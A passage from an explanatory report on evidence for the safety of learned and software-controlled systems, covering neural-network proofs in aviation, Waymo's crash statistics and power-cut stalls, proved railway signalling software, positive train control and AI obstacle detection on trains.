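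The proofs also assume that the inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports that an aircraft is three kilometres away when it is one kilometre away, the network may advise "clear of conflict" because that is the right advice for three kilometres. Engineers can partly allow for this by proving that small input errors do not change the advice. Katz and colleagues tried this at five arbitrary input points. At one of them, an input change of 0.05 on the network's scale could alter the advice, but a change of 0.025 could not. Such a result helps if engineers know how large the sensor's errors can be, but not if the sensor has failed completely.

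Rounding is a smaller worry. For speed, Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It checks for accumulated errors, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees a correct result. The computer on the aircraft may also round differently from the one that ran the proof.

Properties are much harder to define for networks that take camera images. The five inputs of ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so an engineer can write down what "directly ahead" means, but nobody can define a runway or a person on a railway track in pixels. The usual substitute is to take one photograph of a runway and prove that the network still recognises it when every pixel changes slightly. In the transformer benchmark, the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness range, which is invisible to people. Such a proof does not cover the same runway in rain, at dusk or from ten metres further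 left, because those images differ from the photograph by far more.

Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network. In a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, researchers trained a network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined this generator to the network that steers. The combined network has only four inputs, an engineer can state limits for each, and nine tools resolved all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce, but testing is needed to find out whether those pictures include everything a real camera might see, such as glare on a wet taxiway.

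### From a safety target to a model's error rate

Where no proof is possible, aircraft developers need another way to decide how good a model must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an emergency-braking system for aircraft on the ground. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are heading for a restricted area. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, a failure of the warning counts as minor and is limited to one in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this limit among the parts of the system, Pai allows the image-recognition component to miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

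The component has 12 images in which to spot each sign. It reports a sign if the model detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin. The developer would need at least 26,393 independent test images to be confident that the measured error rate is close enough to the true one.

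A model that is wrong about one image in ten can therefore satisfy a limit of one failure in 5,000, but this result depends heavily on errors being independent, and successive images of the same sign are not independent. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the model misses it every time, the component fails at least once in 1,000 encounters, five times the limit, while the average error per image barely changes. The same formula would imply that a model with a 2% error rate misses fewer than one sign in a billion, and no regulator should accept that as evidence that the model meets aviation's strictest requirement.

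Pai recognises this, and uses the formula only to set requirements. The developer must verify them by testing the component on realistic sequences of images. By the 3/n rule, showing that it misses at most one sign in 5,000 would take 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. That is a lot of testing, but it is feasible, mainly because the pilots remain the first line of defence and the limit is mild. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

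### The unfinished standard and the rules

Existing aviation guidance expects engineers to trace every piece of software back to a requirement. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee to write guidance for machine learning, where such tracing is not possible. The guidance will be called both ED-324 and ARP6983. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that it aimed to publish the guidance in June 2026. It missed that date, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

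The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, and the draft covers nothing above C. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of known answers and do not change in use, so their training would qualify. But a function meant to prevent mid-air collisions would probably need a higher grade than C. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would be excluded because it learned by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The committee has left that method for a second edition, and EUROCAE lists June 2027 for a study of what it would require.

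Proofs could provide some of the evidence under such a standard. Collins Aerospace contributed a problem to the verification competition for this reason. The networks in the problem estimate how long a mechanical component will last. One required property is that certain changes in the sensor readings never move the estimate in the wrong direction. Seven tools resolved all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 refutations. The results are useful for a maintenance tool, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate.

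European rules are further along than the standard in some respects. In November 2025 the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. They are generic and do not yet change the rules for particular kinds of equipment or operation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would do that. A conference paper by EASA (2026) lists the agency's recent work up to September but does not mention a second proposal.

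In the paper, EASA says an applicant should state what the system is for and where its limits lie, show that the training data represents those conditions, test the model on abnormal cases, and monitor it in service. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, according to EASA. The effort should match the risk, so a tool whose output someone else fully checks may need no approval of its own. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present, and took comments until August. The draft is the last in a planned series of guidance papers and is not binding.

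In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it does not specify what evidence from an applicant will be enough. The FAA has often recognised industry standards instead of writing its own, and may do the same with ARP6983. Until it does, a company has to justify a learned component under guidance written for conventional software.

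## Driverless taxis and evidence from miles driven

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and they have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. Nobody has proved that a driverless taxi avoids collisions, and nobody could write a complete specification of good driving. Waymo is therefore the strongest counterexample to the view that a learned system needs proof before people can trust it with their lives. Its evidence consists of a safety case that it prepares before releasing new software and crash statistics that it collects afterwards.

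### How many miles are enough

In 2013 Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no more dangerous. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is:

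n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, this is −2.996 divided by −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles. This is the 3/n rule applied to miles instead of hours. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and Google's whole test fleet at the time had 55 cars.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to more than 430 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show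 that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Waymo has since covered the roughly 275 million miles, but largely by running a taxi service, so their conclusion about evidence before release still holds.

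### What Waymo's record settles

By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
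| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's rounded totals and percentages. The intervals are approximate because they treat the human rate as exactly known. For example, a fleet that has three serious crashes could plausibly have a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1 to 15% of that rate, a reduction of 85 to 99%.

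The human figures come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them because its cars spend more time in some districts than in others, and crash rates differ between districts. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human figure would be about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo's own crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

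The figure for serious crashes is the least certain of the three because there are so few of them. Waymo confirms the severity of each one from a police report, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be large, at 86% instead of 95%.

Waymo's record does not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. That distance is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so it would have been too short even if no one had died. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, since it includes motorcycles and rural roads. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it counts deaths in the serious category without reporting them separately.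 It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, and a computer might cause other kinds.

### Objections to the comparison

Average human drivers are a low standard for comparison, because some of them are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A rough check is to remove half of the expected serious crashes and keep the mileage the same. Human drivers would then have had 29 serious crashes, and Waymo's three would be 90% fewer.

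The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that a person would not normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, reports that the driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

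The results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison, which covers injury crashes over a longer period, shows the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but it estimates that the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The measured benefit in a city therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate.

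The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported another limitation of the IIHS study, which is that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to injure. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its better argument is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

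Waymo also combines the miles from every version of its software, but the statistician's calculation assumes that the system doesn't change. Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper on ultrahigh dependability, made this point in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that studies of earlier safety technology also combined different products. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it does not show that next month's software is safe.

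Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The company groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each group, and tests every proposed release against them, including its hardware, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates. It later uses crash statistics to check whether this process works, and says they are not meant to establish what is safe enough. So even in the field with the most operating data, the decision to release a new version does not rest on miles driven.

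Driverless cars can fail when conditions change, as Waymo's did on freeways. Waymo's comparison leaves freeways out because its cars have driven few miles on them. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes 13 incidents in federal records in which the cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". The company suspended freeway trips there and worked on a correction.

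The problem recurred. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that in another incident a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred the company from freeways from 11 November 2026. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there was no collision, but this means that these events would not appear in the comparison with human drivers. Engineers would expect a systematic failure to make several cars repeat the same mistake, as these three did at the closure.

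### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stopped and waited.

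Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and The Voice of San Francisco reports that they stopped 1,593 times. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been on duty, 400 requests for help had arrived at once, and each had taken three minutes to answer, the last car would have waited about 17 minutes. Stopped cars also blocked others, which could then need help too.

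The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's crash statistics include any collision with a stopped car but would not include a patient who died waiting for an ambulance.

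Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters little for a safety case, which has to cover the staff as well as the software. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they request help less often, and it has trained more hotline staff. These measures respond to that emergency, but ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power.

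### Why a shared cause breaks the calculation

Remote assistance is a layer of protection, like the operator who responds to an alarm at Yokkaichi. Suppose that a car needs help at one dark signal in 20, and that help comes too late one time in 100. If the two events are independent, one crossing in 2,000 ends in a stoppage, so 7,000 crossings should produce three or four. San Francisco had 1,593 stoppages. Some may not have been at dark signals, but that could not explain so large a difference. The events were not independent, because the power cut caused both the requests for help and the delays in answering them.

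An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures share a cause. For example, in two fleets of 800 cars, each car might spend one-thousandth of its time stuck. In one fleet the cars get stuck independently, so usually at most one is stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding ten stuck at once is about one in 70 million. In the other fleet all 800 get stuck at the same time, for a total of about nine hours a year. Each car's record is the same in both fleets, but only the second fleet could bring a city's traffic to a halt.

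The 3/n rule has the same weakness. It treats each mile as a separate trial, but a citywide emergency is a single trial, however many miles the fleet drives during it. The 7,000 crossings in December were one test of how the fleet handles a large power cut, and 271 million miles may include no test of how it handles a major earthquake. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company can cope with a major earthquake. Such earthquakes are too rare to provide that proof, so the evidence would have to come from analysis, simulation and drills.

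Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that an emergency might also cut off the cars' wireless connection, in which case extra staff would not help. Smith also questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a state of minimal risk. Engineers classify a car as fully self-driving within its operating conditions (level 4) only if it can reach such a state without human help. Smith suggests that a car that simply pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

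### How regulators use the evidence

The United States has traditionally let carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly after problems appear, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS also had to sort the crash reports by hand, and its president, David Harkey, warned that the present system could not keep track of a large expansion. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crash and mileage data.

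California requires driverless taxis to have permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and separately regulates passenger service through its Public Utilities Commission. A letter from Huneycutt (2026), a commission manager, shows that Waymo had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan when it wanted to expand its area and use a new vehicle. The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter criteria for showing a system is ready, standards for remote staff, and emergency zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. The rules for remote staff and emergency zones address the kind of failure that happened in December but did not appear in crash counts.

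Regulators can use these powers only if they get the information. At a commission hearing in January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed the number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company. At a city hearing in March, a San Francisco supervisor cited the number of stoppages from data Waymo had submitted to the commission. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote assistant handled. The supervisors had little leverage because the state, not the city, regulates the service.

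Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo's main comparison would not demonstrate this, although Waymo also runs simulations against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, similarly requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management as well as testing the vehicle. Neither law lets a company qualify on mileage alone, which is sensible because a new product has not yet been driven on the road.

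### What carries over to heavy industry

At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. With three serious crashes in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious crashes is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the SIL 2 range. The comparison is loose because some of the crashes were probably other drivers' fault and some dangerous failures caused no crash, but it gives an idea of what the largest body of driverless operating data can support. Showing that a continuously running function meets SIL 3 would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

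Industry cannot collect hours on anything like this scale. Ten identical distillation columns running continuously would need about 124 years to reach 11 million hours, and few plants have ten identical columns. The cars share a design and drive on similar streets, so it is reasonable to add their miles together. Two refineries may differ in equipment, raw materials and working practices, so an engineer would have to justify combining their records.

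Frequent small accidents also help road safety researchers. Waymo could show a clear reduction in injuries long before it could show anything about deaths. A chemical plant may go decades without a serious accident, so its operators would have to count warning signs such as alarms and demands on the shutdown system. These help only with accidents that develop gradually enough to give a warning. An error like the one at the construction zones may give no warning until the conditions that trigger it arise.

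The case for early use is also weaker in industry. Waymo cites RAND research that found releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument works because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Conventional shutdown functions already fail less than once in 100 or 1,000 demands, so a delay in replacing them with AI would lead to few deaths. The argument is much stronger where AI would take over a dangerous job from people, such as sorting radioactive waste.

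Waymo's design also depends on a single stalled taxi usually being only a nuisance. If one supplier's AI controlled hundreds of generators and shut them all down when it met an unfamiliar disturbance, it could black out a region, even though each shutdown might be safe for the machine itself. The supplier's support staff would then receive hundreds of calls at once. A company buying such a system should therefore ask what happens when every unit fails together, and whether its own staff can run the plant without the supplier's help.

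Industry could copy how evidence builds up for driverless taxis, through careful introduction in limited conditions, compulsory failure reports, and a published record of how much the systems have run. A plant's record would consist of operating hours, demands on safety systems and software versions, which every company using the product would collect in the same form.

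## Railways: proved signalling software and a legal mandate for automatic braking

Driverless trains carried passengers long before driverless taxis did, mostly on metro lines where tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. Line 14 of the Paris metro has been driverless since October 1998. The city's transport operator, the RATP, required its supplier to provide a mathematical proof with the software that keeps the trains safe. In 2008 the US Congress ordered American railways to install automatic braking. Both demands succeeded, but the American one took five years longer than planned and cost about $14 billion.

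### How the B method turns a specification into code

The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, has programmers prove a program correct as they build it, whereas they usually write it first and then look for mistakes. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes how an engineer writes a specification in the language of logic and sets, turns it into code through a series of increasingly detailed versions, called refinements, and proves that each version conforms to the one before.

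Take a simplified rule for a metro, that a section of track, or block, may hold at most one train. The engineer writes trains(b) for the set of trains in block b, and states a condition that must always hold:

for every block b: number of trains in trains(b) ≤ 1

One operation lets a train enter block b by adding it to trains(b). The software tool then generates a proof obligation, a statement the engineer has to prove, which here is that if the condition holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. The proof fails because b may already contain another train. The engineer therefore discovers, before anyone has written any code, that they forgot to require that trains(b) be empty before a train enters. With that requirement added, the proof succeeds, because the block then contains only the train that has just entered.

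The next version replaces the sets with a list of on-off values, which a small computer can store. The value occupied(b) is on exactly when trains(b) is not empty. This version admits a train if occupied(b) is off, then switches occupied(b) on. The engineer must prove that whenever this version admits a train, the specification would have admitted it too. Later versions add loops and arithmetic, until the text is simple enough for a program to translate into an ordinary programming language.

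For Line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of the language Ada. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in three rounds of testing or in more than 20 years of operation. They work for ClearSy, which develops the main B tool, so they have an interest in the method's reputation.

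They also give figures for a typical on-board program, which applies the emergency brake when a train goes too fast. It generates 23,000 proof obligations, of which the tool proves 83% automatically. An engineer has to guide the proofs of the other 3,900 or so, although AI that writes proofs may reduce this work. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the tool, and had to prove about 450 of them by hand. Later programs are larger. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a train controller with 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations, and reports that proof is a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

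The added rules are a weak point because a wrong rule can make a false statement look proved. In *Scalability of Formal Methods*, david, a contributor to a safety mailing list, mentions that later computer checks of 274 rules found errors in 20, though experts had reviewed such rules carefully. The proof also covers only what the engineers wrote in B. The typical on-board project includes 110,000 lines of conventional code for functions that do not affect safety, and someone has to identify those functions correctly. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that B software cannot reach SIL 4 by itself, because the computer that runs it can fail. Line 14's supplier, Matra Transport International, therefore combined the proved software with a special processor design.

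Line 14's clean record could not have established its safety without the proof. Even if the line had run day and night until 2020, it would have accumulated only about 190,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that supports a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which falls short of SIL 1. Counting the hours of 20 trains separately would reach only SIL 2. The record is more useful as a check on the proof. If the program had many faults, some would probably have appeared in two decades, so the clean record supports the view that the proof was effective.

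### From one metro line to a hundred

According to *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024), Siemens has adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, including Line 4 in Paris, and about 100 lines use an Alstom product whose code also comes from B. Both companies reuse existing B models where they can. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes tools that Siemens wrote to automate refinement steps. The first customer's requirement thus gave suppliers a reason to build skills and tools that made later projects cheaper.

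European standards encouraged this without making it compulsory. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, came out in 2001, when Line 14 was already running, and EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. Like IEC 61508, EN 50128 grades software techniques by SIL. It recommends formal methods, most strongly at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but a supplier may use other techniques if it justifies them. It also sets rules for engineers' tools. Lecomte and colleagues report that certification bodies now accept the B process. In 2017 a platform-door controller in Stockholm, built with a B tool, received a SIL 4 certificate.

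Recommendation alone seems to have had little effect. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, industry is "not particularly interested in using formal methods" unless a standard or a customer requires them, or they make a job about ten times faster. Customer demand led to their use on Line 14 and a later New York subway project, and a standard led to the use of B for smart-card chips. When the engineers tried to use the method to design the chips' circuits as well, the results passed the product tests, but the work was so difficult that it occupied their best people, and the technology found no market.

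Train control software relies on data about where every signal, switch and slope is, and even perfect software will make mistakes if that data is wrong. Until the early 2000s, people checked about 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand, which usually took more than six months. To speed this up, engineers wrote the rules in B's mathematical language, and a computer now does the checking in minutes. Wrong data can be dangerous. After a fatal derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit found that on many curves the automatic brakes were set to act at too high a speed to prevent a derailment.

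### An American law for automatic braking

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) reports that the driver was believed to have missed the signal while texting, and that nothing on that stretch of track could stop the train automatically. Five weeks later the president signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015.

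PTC has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Equipment beside the track sends speed and distance limits to a computer on the train. If the driver is about to break one of these limits, the computer slows or stops the train.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970. It has counted more than 150 crashes since 1969 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented, according to the Omaha Daily Record's *Major Railroad Safety Technology Installed By Deadline*. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates the railways, concluded in 2004 that PTC would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth.

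Most railways could not meet the deadline. They had trouble getting radio frequencies in cities, testing many connected parts, and making one company's software work with another's. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and gave railways that had installed the equipment by then up to two more years to finish. In mid-2018, PTC was operating on 66% of the required freight route miles but only 2% of the passenger network. Two fatal accidents, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened where installation was still under way. On 29 December 2020 the FRA announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 required miles, according to the AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

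The law does not look like good value on the FRA's own estimates, which put the safety benefits at $90 million a year and maintenance at $850 million. Spreading the $14 billion installation cost over 20 years brings the total cost to about $1.55 billion a year, or 17 times the benefit. PTC also does nothing about the main causes of death on American railways. Of 7,695 people killed in ten years, 95% were trespassers or died at level crossings, and only 75 were passengers. A regulator free to spend $14 billion on any kind of railway safety would probably have spent it on level crossings first.

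The case for the law is stronger if it includes benefits to the railways' business. The FRA thought these could eventually reach $4 billion a year, because trains could run closer together and use less fuel. But these benefits depend on a more advanced system that tracks every train continuously, and American railways chose a cheaper one that barely met the law's requirements. The Congressional Research Service attributes that choice to the advanced system's extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. Some companies had been developing the advanced system for their own reasons before 2008, so the law may have delayed the more useful technology.

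### Buying proof and ordering brakes

| | Paris Line 14 | Positive train control |
|---|---|---|
| Who demanded it | The RATP, for one new line | Congress, for about 60,000 miles of existing track |
| Who paid | The RATP, as the buyer | Mostly the railways, with state and local governments paying for commuter lines and about $2 billion in federal loans and grants |
| Was the technology ready? | Yes, after years of support from the RATP | Partly; earlier systems worked, but not across the whole network |
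| What the requirement named | A method (proof) | A result (preventing four kinds of accident) |
| Evidence of safety | Proof that the code matches its specification, and tests | FRA certification of each railway's system |

Of the two requirements, only the French one produced technology backed by a new kind of evidence. The RATP could ask for a particular method because it had supported that method for years and knew suppliers could use it. A buyer that names a method nobody has mastered may get no bids, or a proof of something trivial. Congress avoided that risk by letting the railways choose their technology, but this also left them with no reason to provide more evidence than the FRA asked for.

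Purchasing would not have worked for PTC, however, because somebody had to compel all the companies to act together. In the United States, passenger and freight trains often share tracks, so if a commuter railway equips only its own trains, an unequipped freight train can still hit them. The FRA explained in 1998 that passenger operators could not make their lines much safer unless freight companies invested as well. At Chatsworth, the cost of equipping freight locomotives was reportedly one reason the line had no automatic system.

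A mandate also gives people a reason to look for ways around it. The law covered freight lines that carried certain toxic materials, so railways could avoid it on a line by rerouting those materials. The FRA eventually accepted such changes, which were expected to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles from the mandate. The RATP did not have this problem because it could refuse a system without the proof.

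Neither approach guarantees that anyone will use the equipment properly. In 2013, a train in Spain took a curve too fast and 79 passengers died. Investigators found that the train control system had been off because it was malfunctioning.

### Learned obstacle detection on open track

The computers on Line 14 and in PTC work from data on where trains may go, and do not look for a fallen tree or a child on the track. A driverless train on an ordinary railway has to detect such obstacles, and AI is used for this. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from the German research project safe.trAIn, describes the safety of such trains as "still unsolved in general". A safe.trAIn presentation (2025) added that the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a SIL. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*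 (October 2026) still found no standard route to certification for neural networks.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to supply the missing evidence. It covers freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The system must miss an obstacle no more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. But published results suggested that a single image classifier, learned or conventional, would be wrong at least 2% of the time.

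Their answer is redundancy. Each module contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and the train carries three modules. It keeps going only if all six channels see a clear track. Suppose that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, independently of the others, and that the train meets two obstacles (or spells of bad visibility) a day. The rate of dangerous misses is then:

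(2/24) × (0.04 × 0.04)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the design could be certified already.

The conclusion depends on the channels failing independently. If one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object at dusk, is so hard to detect that all six channels miss it, the rate rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. The rate stays within the limit only if shared misses occur for fewer than one obstacle in 830,000. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test for independence by comparing which pixels each channel relied on, and to retrain the network if the choices are related. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting among programs also applies here, because ordinary amounts of testing cannot rule out a shared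 failure this rare.

The European railway standards are also an obstacle, because they accept redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, and an error in what a network has learned is systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want to use UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The design would also have to avoid unnecessary braking. If each of the six channels raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake without cause about every 17 hours.

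Adding a proved component around the AI does not necessarily help. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) uses the B method to model a train that reads signals with a neural network. A safety shield, programmed with the signals' locations, stopped the train if the network detected no signal at an expected position. A second checker tested whether each detection was justified. In several of the simulated set-ups, only 63 to 83% of runs were safe, and adding the checker to the shield made the results worse. The paper attributes these results to the imperfect network and the signals it still missed. The shield could not read signals itself, so it still depended on the network.

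### Leaving AI out of the safety function

The largest recent German trial avoided the problem by not using AI for safety functions. AutomatedTrain ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42.6 million of public money. It aimed to have trains drive themselves between the sidings and their first or last station, with no passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), from the railway programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, explains that, under current standards, the project planned no safety function based on AI or machine learning. The system reacts in the same way to any object on the track, without trying to tell a person from a shopping trolley. It compares what it detects with a digital map so that it does not brake for the railway's own equipment.

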